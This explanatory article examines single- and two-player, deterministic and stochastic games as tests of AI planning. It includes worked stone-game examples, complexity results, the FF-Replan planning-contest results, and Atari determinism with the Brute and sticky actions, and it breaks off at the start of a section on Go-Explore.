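# Single-player and two-player, deterministic and stochastic games as tests of planning and reasoning in AI systems

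## The four kinds of game and what each demands of a player

Games have served as tests of artificial intelligence since before any computer could play them well. Claude Shannon presented a design for a chess program in 1949. Alan Turing and David Champernowne had finished one by 1950, but the computer Turing tried it on in 1952 could not run it, so he played a game by following the algorithm on paper, taking about half an hour a move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, traces the history from these early programs to Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. More recently, researchers have had language models play games. Games have appealed to researchers throughout for much the same reasons: the rules are explicit, the legal moves can be counted and the result is a number.

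Games fall into four kinds, depending on whether the player faces an opponent and whether chance affects the results of actions. Sokoban, in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares, has neither an opponent nor chance. 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles and a new tile appears in a random empty cell after each move, has chance but no opponent. Chess and Go have an opponent but no chance, and backgammon has both. *PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers all four kinds in one benchmark for language models; most benchmarks cover fewer.

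A system that does well at one kind of game and badly at another may lack a specific ability, such as planning, handling chance or predicting an opponent. But the kinds also differ in what counts as a correct answer, how hard the worst cases are and how much evidence a single result provides, and these differences can also affect scores.

### States, actions and turns

A game has a set of states, including a start state. In each state s, a player chooses from a set of legal actions, A(s). Play stops at terminal states, where each player receives a payoff. A transition function T determines what follows an action. In a deterministic game, T(s, a) is a single state. In a stochastic game, T(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A single-player game of this kind is called a Markov decision process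 in the literature on planning and learning.

A two-player game also needs a function that assigns each state to the player whose turn it is. In the competitive games that benchmarks mostly use, the payoffs sum to a constant, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

*OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper behind a DeepMind software library of games, describes chance as a special player with a fixed policy. A die, for example, always "chooses" each face with probability one sixth, whatever the other players do. The four kinds of game then differ in whether a player faces chance, an opponent, both or neither. A player can look up a die's probabilities and average over them, but an opponent's policy is usually unknown, and in a competitive game the opponent chooses it to work against the player.

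### Four stones, four games

A very small game is enough to show what each kind demands. It starts with a pile of four stones, and each move removes one or two.

Suppose first that one player wants to clear the pile in as few moves as possible. Let V(n) be the fewest moves that clear n stones. Then V(0) = 0, and for larger piles

V(n) = 1 + min{V(n−1), V(n−2)},

where the second option exists only if n is at least 2. Working upwards, V(1) = 1, V(2) = 1, V(3) = 2 and V(4) = 2. The solution is a plan, a fixed sequence of actions: take two, take two. The player could write it down, close their eyes and carry it out. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes classical planning in just these terms: the agent cannot observe the state at all, but knows the starting point and the effect of every action with certainty.

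Now let chance in. An attempt to take two stones works with probability 0.4 and otherwise removes nothing, while taking one always works. The old plan, carried out blindly, clears the pile in two moves only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). A player who keeps trying until each attempt works needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 moves per pair of stones, which is 5 moves on average. To find the best play, let E(n) be the lowest expected number of moves:

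E(n) = min{1 + E(n−1), 1 + 0.4·E(n−2) + 0.6·E(n)}.

E(n) appears on both sides of the equation because a failed attempt leaves the pile unchanged. If attempting two is the better choice at n, then E(n) = 2.5 + E(n−2), so each step compares 1 + E(n−1) with 2.5 + E(n−2). This gives E(1) = 1, E(2) = min{2, 2.5} = 2, E(3) = min{3, 3.5} = 3 and E(4) = min{4, 4.5} = 4. The player should always take one, because attempting two removes only 0.8 stones on average. Attempting two would be slower at any success rate below one half.

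This calculation, called expectimax, averages over the chance outcomes of each action and picks the action with the best average, which is the lowest when the quantity is a cost such as moves. In general it produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state that might arise. Here the best policy never gambles, so a fixed sequence of four single takes does equally well. A policy can do better than any fixed sequence if the player must clear the four stones within three moves. The best policy tries for two stones first. If that works, two single takes clear the rest. If it fails, the player must try for two on both remaining moves. This policy succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 49.6%. No sequence of three actions fixed in advance succeeds more than 40% of the time, because it cannot react to the first result.

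A stochastic game can be treated as a collection of deterministic games, one for each way the chance events could fall. *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023) uses this idea for training. Before each practice match, the program draws the outcomes of all chance events with the right probabilities, which leaves a deterministic game to play. But a player who knows those outcomes in advance has an easier task than one who must choose before learning them. A player who knew which attempts at two would work could clear the four stones in about 3.06 moves on average, while the true optimum is 4.

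Bring in an opponent and take chance out again. Two players alternate, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Let w(n) be 1 if the player to move can force a win from n stones and 0 otherwise. An empty pile is lost for the player to move, because the other side has just taken the last stone, so w(0) = 0. After that

w(n) = max{1 − w(n−1), 1 − w(n−2)}.

The "1 −" accounts for the opponent, since a move is worth one minus the value of the position it leaves them. So w(1) = 1 and w(2) = 1, but w(3) = 0 because both moves from three stones leave the opponent a winning pile. With four stones, taking one guarantees a win, so w(4) = 1, although taking two loses against correct play.

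The method is minimax, which picks the move whose worst possible outcome is best. The solution is again more than a plan, because it must include a reply to every move the opponent can make. After the first move, for example, the player has to take two if the opponent took one, and one if the opponent took two.

Minimax guarantees a player a minimum result, which can be less than the player could get against a particular opponent. From three stones, every move has the minimax value 0, so minimax gives no basis for choosing between them. But a player who knows that the opponent always takes one stone should take one, because the opponent will then leave a single stone and the player will win. Taking two would leave the last stone for the opponent. A prediction of what a particular opponent will do is called an opponent model, and forming one is a different ability from looking ahead.

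The last version has both the opponent and the 0.4 rule, and a failed attempt passes the turn. Now w(n) is the probability that the player to move wins:

w(n) = max{1 − w(n−1), 0.4·(1 − w(n−2)) + 0.6·(1 − w(n))}.

With one stone left, w(1) = 1. With two left, taking one leaves the last stone for the opponent, so the player must try for both: w(2) = 0.4 + 0.6·(1 − w(2)), which gives w(2) = 1/1.6 = 0.625. With three left, taking one yields 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, and attempting two yields the same. With four left, taking one yields 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, while attempting two yields 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.375. Taking one is still best, but it wins only 62.5% of games. This calculation is called expectiminimax, and it uses a maximum for the player, a minimum for the opponent and an average for chance.

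| Game | What solves it | Best first move | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, deterministic | a plan | take two | 2 moves |
| Alone, attempts at two may fail | a policy (expectimax) | take one | 4 moves |
| Opponent, deterministic | a minimax strategy | take one | wins 100% |
| Opponent, attempts at two may fail | an expectiminimax strategy | take one | wins 62.5% |

The table has two implications for reading real benchmarks. First, the best opening move is the same in three of the four games, but for different reasons. Taking one stone is best in solo play because it is faster, and against an opponent because it leaves three stones. A player that always takes one would look perfect in the solo game with chance but would lose the deterministic two-player game to any competent opponent. Second, adding the 0.4 rule lowers a perfect player's win rate from 100% to 62.5% without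 any loss of skill. A lower score in the stochastic version of a game is therefore not evidence that a player handles chance poorly until someone has calculated, or at least estimated, what good play would have scored.

### Chance, hidden information and simultaneous moves

People use "stochastic" loosely for any game in which a player is unsure of something. At least three situations hide under the word.

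Hidden information is already fixed when the player decides, but the player cannot see it, whereas a chance event has not happened yet. *OpenSpiel* makes this distinction precise by grouping together the histories (sequences of past actions) that the player to move cannot tell apart. In a game of perfect information, each group contains one history. Backgammon has perfect information despite its dice because both players see every roll. So does Pig, in which a player rolls a die as many times as they choose but loses the turn's points on a 1. Poker has imperfect information because a player cannot distinguish the history in which the opponent was dealt a king from the one in which the card was a queen.

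Hidden information, unlike chance, gives a player reason to find things out and to conceal what they know. If the stones in the deterministic duel were covered, the player to move might know only that there were four or five, with equal probability, while the opponent could see them. Taking one stone wins if there are four and taking two wins if there are five, so a blind choice wins half the time and a peek under the cover would make the win certain. Peeking doesn't help with the 0.4 rule, because there is nothing to see. In Kuhn poker, a simplified version of poker with a three-card deck and one card per player, the deal is the only chance event. Each bet after it may reveal something about the bettor's card, and a player who bets only on good cards gives them away.

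Games with simultaneous moves, such as Rock, Paper, Scissors, involve hidden information even without cards or dice. *OpenSpiel* shows that such a game is equivalent to one with turns, in which the first player writes down a choice and lays the paper face down before the second player chooses. A predictable player can therefore be exploited. In an example from *Concurrent Reachability Games*, one player throws a snowball at the left or right window while the other independently picks a window at the same moment. An opponent who knows a fixed sequence of throws can dodge forever, but a thrower who picks at random will eventually hit with probability one. Players don't need to randomise in turn-based games of perfect information, with or without dice.

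Theorists keep these properties separate. *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger) distinguishes turn-based from concurrent games and, separately, deterministic from stochastic ones, even among games where nothing else is hidden. Benchmark designers often merge these properties. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies Pig, Kuhn poker, the bluffing game Liar's Dice, a sealed-bid auction and a negotiation as "probabilistic", though only Pig tests how a player handles chance with everything in view. An average score across such a group cannot show that a model handles probabilities well, because the score also depends on bluffing, bargaining and guessing an opponent's card.

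### Search when the tree is too large

The recursions above visit every position. This is feasible with four stones but not in chess, which has about 10^47 legal positions by Plaat's estimate. The older remedy, already present in Turing's program, is to look a limited number of moves ahead and evaluate the positions where the search stops by a rule of thumb, such as counting pieces.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which arrived in 2006 and transformed computer Go, estimates the value of moves by simulating many continuations. Each round has four steps. The program moves down the tree it has built so far, choosing a move at each position; it adds a new position when it reaches one outside the tree; it plays on from there, often at random, to the end of the game; and it uses the result to update the average for every position it passed in the tree. Choosing moves based on earlier results makes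 this better than blind sampling. In the common version, UCT, the program picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)), where Q is the average result of action a so far, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the program has tried that action there, and c sets the weight on exploring. This favours moves that have done well and moves that the program has hardly tried. To handle an opponent, the program only has to change the sign of the values at alternate levels, as *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) explains, so that the search favours moves that are good for whoever is to play. For dice, *OpenSpiel*'s implementation adds chance nodes to the tree and samples them with their true probabilities. *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that in solo games with chance, the probability of choosing a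 wrong move at the root goes to zero as the simulations increase, but this does not guarantee good play with a limited number of simulations. With a thousand simulations, MCTS can be close to perfect on a small board and poor on a large one, which matters whenever a benchmark uses it as the baseline for judging a new system.

### How hard the worst cases are

Complexity theory gives another way to compare the four kinds of game. It deals with families of games whose boards can grow, and their complexity depends heavily on whether the number of moves is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the board.

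With such a bound, deciding whether a solo deterministic puzzle has a solution is in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a winning plan, which the computer checks by playing it through. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey by Demaine and Hearn, reports that the general case is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. They use Constraint Logic, a family of games in which a player reverses arrows in a network while keeping enough arrows pointing into each junction. *Acyclic Constraint Logic and Games* (2016) describes the bounded solo version, where the player may reverse each arrow at most once, so the number of arrows limits the number of moves.

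When there is an opponent, a winning strategy may no longer be a short proof that a player can win. It must answer every possible reply at every turn, so it can be exponentially long when written out in full. Whether a player can win becomes a question of the form "is there a move for me such that, for every move of yours, there is a move for me...". This alternation is typical of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That much memory is enough because the program can explore one line of play at a time and discard it afterwards. Demaine and Hearn report that bounded two-player games are PSPACE-complete in general.

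Christos Papadimitriou showed in *Games against nature* (1985) that playing against chance is, in the worst case, no easier than playing against an opponent. Feigenbaum (1998) describes the construction in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*. The moves still alternate and the game keeps its polynomial bound, but the second player tosses fair coins, and the problem is to decide whether the first player can win with probability at least one half. The problems that can be expressed this way are exactly those in PSPACE. The game tree has the same shape, with averages in place of minimums, and a policy must still cover every branch. Adding dice to a bounded two-player game also keeps it in PSPACE, because the tree can still be evaluated one line of play at a time. Feigenbaum notes that no complexity class is known to match imperfect-information games as robustly as PSPACE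 matches these perfect-information games.

Games become harder to solve when there is no polynomial limit on their length. Unbounded solo puzzles are PSPACE-complete in general, and *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) points out that Sokoban has no polynomial limit on the length of its solutions. Unbounded two-player games, including chess, checkers and Go on boards of growing size, are EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Chance has a similar effect on a solo player. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* cites a proof that planning from a compact description is EXPTIME-complete when transitions are stochastic. The difficulty comes from the compact description, because a page of rules can describe more states than anyone could list. The same survey shows that, given a complete list of the states and a fixed discount on future rewards, a computer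 can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the list.

We can infer little about any particular game from these results. Nim, a two-player game with several heaps of stones, has a simple arithmetical rule for perfect play. So does the deterministic stone duel, where the rule is to leave a multiple of three. Benchmarks also use boards of fixed and often small size. A model can therefore fail at a small solo puzzle and play a card game competently without contradicting Papadimitriou's results.

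### What a score can show

A solo score can be absolute. The optimum for the four stones is two moves, however other players have done, and a Sokoban level is solved only when every box is in place. A win rate depends on the opponent, and so can the ranking of two players. Suppose two crude players of the deterministic stone duel each move first from four stones. Player A always takes one, and Player B takes two whenever it can. Against an opponent who always takes one, A loses every game and B wins every game, but the results reverse against an opponent who takes two whenever possible.

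The usual way to turn many such results into one ranking is the Elo rating, after the chess organiser Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a draw as half a win, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each game A's rating changes by K·(S_A − E_A), where S_A is the actual result and K sets the size of the step. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1200 has no meaning outside the pool of players that produced it. The formula also assumes that players can be ranked on a single scale of strength, but the two crude stone players show that this is not always true. A player who always wins has no finite rating. A perfect first player therefore has an infinite lead in the deterministic duel, but under the 0.4 rule its lead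 over an equally perfect opponent is about 89 points.

How many games does a win rate need? If a player wins each game independently with probability p, the standard error of the win rate over n games is √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For evenly matched players the standard error is 0.5/√n. To separate an observed rate of 55% from 50%, the interval must reach no further than 0.05:

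1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.05, so n = (0.98/0.05)² ≈ 384.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because a player whose true rate is 55% will score below 55% in about half of such matches, and the interval will then include 50%. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes about 780 games. After 50 games the interval extends 14 percentage points each way, which is narrow enough to distinguish a strong player from a very weak one but little more.

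Testing a player on solo games with chance also takes repeated plays, though often fewer. The player who keeps trying to take two stones needs 5 moves on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so roughly 29 plays are enough to distinguish that average from the optimal 4.

The standard error formula assumes that games are independent, an assumption that can fail completely in deterministic games. If neither the rules nor the players involve any randomness, every game from the same position is identical, and 384 games provide no more information than one. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, which makes the games vary, but the number of games doesn't show by how much. Experimenters learn more from the same number of games by varying the starting positions and letting each side move first equally often.

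## The 2004 probabilistic planning contest, won by a planner that ignored probabilities

The International Planning Competition began in 1998 for programs that solve single-player deterministic problems. A program receives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, and returns a plan. In 2004 the competition added a track in which actions had random results, so a robot arm might drop a block or a truck might end up in the wrong city. The organisers hoped to bring classical planning researchers together with researchers who compute policies for Markov decision processes. Most entrants built their programs on Markov decision processes. The winner, FF-Replan, planned as though every action had only one possible result.

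A fixed plan can fail as soon as an action has an unlucky result, so the organisers scored programs as they played. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes the procedure. A server sent the program a state, the program replied with an action, and the server drew the result at random and sent back the new state. For each of the twenty problems, a program had 15 minutes to play 30 times. Reaching the goal earned points, and some problems deducted points for actions. Seven teams entered ten programs.

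### How FF-Replan worked

Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) explain the method in *FF-Replan*. The program first turns the problem into a deterministic one. FF, a fast classical planner, then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The program carries out this sequence until the server reports an unexpected state, and FF then makes a new plan from that state.

A planner can remove chance from a problem in two ways. Suppose picking up a block works 75% of the time and otherwise drops the block on the table. The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome, so it planned as if picking up a block always worked. A later version turned every outcome into a separate action, so FF could choose between "pick up the block" and "drop the block on the table" as if it controlled both.

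Each version has a different weakness. In a problem called Zeno Travel, each attempt to finish boarding a plane succeeds with probability 1/20. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so the first version treats boarding as impossible and finds no plan. The all-outcomes version keeps trying until boarding succeeds. But it treats a 1/20 chance the same as a certainty, so it chooses the shortest plan, however unlikely that plan is to work. In the solo stone game with chance, it would keep trying to take two stones and need five moves on average instead of four.

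### Results in 2004 and 2006

Fourteen of the twenty problems in the 2004 contest came from two families. In Blocksworld, the player builds towers of blocks, and a block slips onto the table 25% of the time. In Boxworld, the player delivers boxes, and a truck gets lost on 20% of its drives. FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 runs on twelve of these fourteen problems, while the runner-up, mGPT, did so on five.

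The other six problems were less favourable. This table gives the number of successful runs out of 30, with the average that perfect play would achieve:

| Problem | FF-Replan, most likely outcome (the winner) | FF-Replan, all outcomes (tested later) | Best other planner | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | 3 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Tireworld, no roadside help | 7 | 7 | 16 | 17 |
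| Towers of Hanoise | 0 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| Fileworld | 14 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Tireworld, roadside help | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Zeno Travel | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In Tireworld, a car gets a flat tyre on 15% of its moves and is stranded if it has no spare. The shortest route takes nine moves and passes no spares, so it succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, or 23%. FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, which matches that rate. Younes and colleagues calculate that a driver who makes detours to collect spares can succeed 57% of the time. The table leaves out one planner's 30 successes because a server bug had allowed that planner to take illegal actions.

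Towers of Hanoise is the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a risk of losing a disk for good. Moving two disks at once is quicker but much riskier until the largest disk has moved. The best policy moves single disks first and pairs afterwards, and succeeds 62% of the time. Always moving pairs succeeds 37% of the time, which matches the 11 successes of the all-outcomes version.

Some low scores in the table have causes other than ignoring chance. FF-Replan probably ran out of time in Fileworld, where its 14 successful runs took about 60 seconds each and used about 14 of the 15 minutes allowed. In Exploding Blocksworld, a block may blow up when the player puts it down and destroy whatever is underneath. FF-Replan did badly there but still beat every other entrant, partly because four of its five general-purpose rivals did not attempt the problem.

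Success rates also leave out penalties. In the second Tireworld problem, a stranded driver can call for help, but the call subtracts as much from the score as reaching the goal adds. FF-Replan reached the goal in every run but did not earn a positive score. When the organisers ranked the programs on the six problems alone, it ranked below four other entrants.

The 2006 contest had four entrants, according to Bonet and Givan (2006), in *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition*. The International Planning Competition lists FPG, a program that learned its policy, as the winner. FF-Replan did not enter, but its developers ran it afterwards on the same nine families of problems. These are the percentages of successful runs:

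| Problems | Dead ends? | FF-Replan, all outcomes | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FPG | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 86 | 77 | 63 | 100 |
| Elevators | no | 93 | 93 | 76 | 100 |
| Random | no | 100 | 73 | 65 | 5 |
| Zeno | no | 100 | 7 | 27 | 7 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | yes | 52 | 52 | 43 | 31 |
| Drive | yes | 71 | 0 | 56 | 9 |
| Pitchcatch | yes | 54 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
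| Schedule | yes | 51 | 0 | 54 | 1 |
| Tireworld | yes | 82 | 69 | 75 | 91 |

Averaged over the nine families, the all-outcomes version succeeded in 77% of runs, FPG in 54%, and the version that had won in 2004 in 41%. Much of the later success therefore depended on how the program converted probabilistic problems into deterministic ones. The all-outcomes version could still be slow to reach the goal, and its successful runs in Pitchcatch took 588 actions on average, compared with 20 for FPG.

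### Why ignoring chance worked

A player who drops a block can pick it up again with a few extra moves, and a lost truck can drive back. In problems like these, the most useful outcome is usually also the most likely, and the planner can recover by replanning when it isn't.

Speed also mattered, because the number of possible arrangements in Blocksworld grows exponentially with the number of blocks. Programs that tried to find a good action for a large share of those arrangements often ran out of time and scored nothing, whereas FF only had to find one path to the goal. The contest therefore largely tested how quickly planners could solve big problems, and winning it was weak evidence that a planner could handle chance.

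This also helps to explain the 2006 results in problems with dead ends, which are states from which the goal cannot be reached. When Yoon and colleagues investigated their own program's surprisingly good scores, they found that explosions mattered much less in the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld than in the 2004 version. Many of the Tireworld maps required no careful choice of route, and FF-Replan was lucky on some of the others.

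### When ignoring chance costs points

If a planner that disregards probabilities can win a probabilistic contest, perhaps planners don't need probabilities at all. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, answered by defining a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, in which removing the chance throws away information that a planner needs. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal guide to their work, gives three conditions:

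- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
- Where the paths diverge, the player's choice of action affects which one the player ends up on.
- There is a dead end that the player can make less likely by choosing a different action, and both actions leave some chance of reaching the goal.

The last condition excludes dead ends that no planner can avoid, because a careful planner has no advantage there. It also excludes actions that can only lead to failure, because even FF-Replan would not choose them.

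Little and Thiebaux's tireworld example meets all three conditions. The roads form a triangle. The shortest road to the goal runs along one side and has no spare tyres, while a road twice as long follows the other two sides and has a spare at every stop. Suppose each move has a 40% chance of causing a flat, and a flat on arrival at the goal does no harm. If the short road takes two moves, the driver must reach one stop without a flat, and the chance of success is 60%. With four moves there are three such stops, and the chance is 0.6³, or 22%. With six moves it is 8%. On the long road the driver always reaches the goal, because a flat tyre can be replaced at any stop.

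Both versions of FF-Replan take the short road. The most-likely version plans as if flats never happen, and the all-outcomes version plans as if it could choose not to have one. Replanning doesn't help once the car is stranded, because no plan can then reach the goal.

A natural fix is to turn each outcome with probability p into an action with cost −ln p, so that the plan with the lowest total cost is the one whose exact sequence of outcomes is most probable. This works in another of Little and Thiebaux's examples, in which a person stuck on a roof can call for someone to put the ladder back, which always works, or climb down without it and die 40% of the time. Calling has a cost of 0, and climbing has a cost of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. But the fix fails on the triangle, because it ignores whether a spare tyre is available when a flat happens. A move without a flat has a cost of 0.51 on either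 road, so the long road's total cost is twice as high.

The dead-end condition makes sense if only reaching the goal counts. When actions lower the score, chance can matter even without dead ends, as it did in the Tireworld problem with roadside help.

### The case for replanning, and planning in hindsight

Replanning is still a reasonable strategy. It responds to what happens and spends no time on states that never come up. A program that would play perfectly after a week of calculation scores nothing in a contest with a 15-minute limit. Where mistakes are easy to undo, working out the odds in advance may not be worth the effort.

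FF-Replan's developers also saw ways to account for some of the uncertainty while keeping the planner fast. In one, called policy rollout, the program tries each available action in simulation, runs FF-Replan from there many times and averages the results. In the roof example, climbing would reach the ground in 60% of simulations, and calling for help would do so in all of them. Yoon and colleagues tried a prototype on the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld, and it did significantly better than plain FF-Replan.

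The other is hindsight optimisation. The program draws random numbers that settle in advance how every action would turn out at each future step. It solves the resulting deterministic problem, notes the first action of the plan and repeats the process with new numbers. Unlike FF-Replan, it cannot choose which outcomes its actions have. The developers suggested picking the action that came first most often, but this rule can go wrong. The climb succeeds in 60% of the sampled futures and is quicker than waiting for the ladder, so the rule would pick climbing. Testing each first action in every sampled future and averaging the results is safer, and it favours calling for help.

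Averaging over sampled futures still makes some actions look better than they are, because the program plans for each future with the random outcomes already given. Suppose a player can either take a route that succeeds 90% of the time or walk to a table and call a coin toss, which succeeds half the time. Each sampled future includes the result of the toss, so the program always plans the correct call and rates walking to the table as certain to succeed. Hindsight optimisation also takes a lot of computation, since every decision requires solving many planning problems. Later researchers reduced the computation by ruling out unpromising actions and reusing earlier plans.

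### How later contests changed

Later organisers chose problems on which naive replanning did badly, including the triangular tireworld in 2008. RFF won that year. It still used FF to make plans, but it also planned in advance for states outside those plans that execution was likely to reach.

The 2011 contest introduced a new language for describing problems that made it easy to include many chance events at once, such as machines failing independently. With twenty such events, a single action can have about a million outcomes, too many to turn each into a separate action. ICAPS, the conference that hosts the contest, lists PROST as the 2011 winner for problems where the full state is observable. PROST uses Monte Carlo tree search. It solves a deterministic version of the problem only to get initial estimates, which the simulations then correct. PROST won again in 2014, and a descendant,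 Prost-DD, won in 2018.

The probabilistic track's website, IPPC, lists the 2023 contest as the seventh. In *Call for Participation*, Sanner (2022) announced problems from operations research, energy systems, transport and recommendation systems. One entrant, DiSProD, calculated how distributions of states would change over time instead of sampling individual futures.

Random outcomes test reasoning about chance only if ignoring them lowers a planner's score. Younes and colleagues had already concluded from the 2004 results that adding occasional failures to a deterministic problem was not enough. Yoon and colleagues suggested running a replanner on the problems while designing the contest to make sure that it does badly. The gap between the replanner and perfect play then shows how much a planner can gain by taking chance into account. On the 2004 Tireworld map, this gap was 34 percentage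 points, which 30 runs per planner would usually detect. In Towers of Hanoise, the gap between the best policy and always moving pairs was 25 points, which 30 runs each would detect only about half the time.

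## Atari games with and without added randomness

FF-Replan won a probabilistic planning contest because ignoring chance rarely hurt its performance much. By contrast, the Atari games that researchers used to test AI systems contained no randomness, so a program could score well by memorising button presses.

The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard test bed, runs Atari 2600 games on an emulator. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), each screen has 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and the player chooses among 18 joystick actions. The aim was to test whether one program could learn dozens of different games without being told anything about them. The games count as single-player here because the enemies follow fixed code and are in effect part of the rules.

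In the original version, every game began in the same state, and the same list of actions always earned the same score. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, trace this to the console, which had no source of randomness. Programmers instead computed "random" numbers from a starting value stored on the cartridge. The calculation kept running during the title screen, so people's games differed depending on how long they took to start playing. A program that always starts at the same moment gets the same numbers each time.

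### The Brute

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a program called the Brute, which some of them designed to exploit this. The Brute stores every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the screens and points that followed, in a branching tree. After each game it works backwards through the moves it has just made and updates

Q(h, a) = r + max_b Q(h′, b).

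Here h is the history of the game so far, r is the points earned by action a, and h′ is the history after that action. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so Q(h, a) is the most points the Brute has ever collected from h onward when it took action a. In a deterministic game, it can always collect them again by repeating the same actions.

The Brute plays the best sequence it has found and occasionally presses a random button. Suppose its best game scored 300 points, and a random press 40 seconds into the next game leads to a score of 350. From then on, it repeats the first 40 seconds of the old game and continues with the new ending. The tree contains screens, but the Brute does not use them to recognise situations, so if two different sequences lead to the same screen, nothing it learns about one helps with the other.

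Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two programs that learn to respond to what is on the screen. DQN, a neural network from 2015, learns directly from the pixels. Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST uses hand-designed features that describe the positions of coloured blobs. Each program played for 50 million frames, about nine and a half days of continuous play, and its score was the average of its last 100 games. The Brute scored about twice as much as either learner in Space Invaders and also won in Asterix, but lost in the other three games. In an earlier comparison with a different scoring procedure, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. A high Atari score was therefore poor evidence that a program could respond to what was on the screen.

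### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the last action it executed instead of executing the player's new one. The probability that the old action runs for exactly k extra frames is 0.25^k × 0.75, so the average delay is a third of a frame, or less than a hundredth of a second.

Such a delay barely affects a player watching the screen, but it ruins a memorised sequence. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After a delay, the screens no longer match the stored history, and the Brute is on a branch of the tree that it has rarely or never visited.

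These are the average scores without and with sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | Sarsa, without | Sarsa, with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
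| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With added randomness, the Brute's score fell by 96% in Asterix, 90% in Space Invaders, 87% in Seaquest and 62% in Beam Rider. Its Freeway score was already near zero without the randomness. DQN's score fell by no more than 11% in any game, and its average rose slightly in two.

Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's scores fell substantially. But Sarsa's scores fell 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, and with 24 runs in each condition, these drops are too large to be noise. Sarsa may have relied a little on exact repetition, or the games may have become harder for any player. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no perfect player for comparison.

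### Weaker remedies

Hausknecht and Stone had already tested three other ways to add randomness, using two neural networks produced by simulated evolution. One had evolved in deterministic games and memorised action sequences, while the other had evolved with 0.5% of its actions replaced by random ones. A good method would worsen the first network's play but not the second's.

The simplest way to add randomness is to make the player do nothing for a random number of frames at the start of the game. With up to 499 idle frames, the memorising network's score changed in 60 of the 61 games. The exception was Pitfall, where it scored zero with or without the idle frames. But the second network also did much worse.

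This test makes random starts look more effective than they are, because the memorising network had evolved with a single starting point. Everything after the start remains deterministic, so a program that trains with random starts can learn a separate sequence for each one. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under these conditions, and that idle frames have no effect in Freeway. Starting from positions in a human's game has the same weakness and makes scores harder to compare. For example, a player can score 21 points in a full game of Pong but not from a position near the end.

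Replacing some actions with random ones keeps the whole game unpredictable. Hausknecht and Stone found that a rate of 0.5% was enough to disrupt the memorising network. But a random action can kill a careful player. In Q\*bert, the character hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping over the edge. With sticky actions, the player can release the joystick shortly before the edge and will probably be safe. Another method makes each action last a random number of frames, but then the player cannot react until the action ends.

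Of the ways to add randomness that Hausknecht and Stone tested, repeating actions at random, the forerunner of sticky actions, worked best because it hurt the memorising network most and the other network least. They also suggested two-player games, where the opponent would supply the unpredictability, though this only works if the opponent varies its play.

### The dispute over Go-Explore

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of deadly rooms and may need thousands of actions to earn the first points. In Machado and colleagues' tests, after 200 million frames with sticky actions, DQN averaged zero points and Sarsa averaged 574. In November 2018, Uber announced that its program Go-Explore had scored more than 35,000 points, over three times the previous record, without game-specific knowledge.

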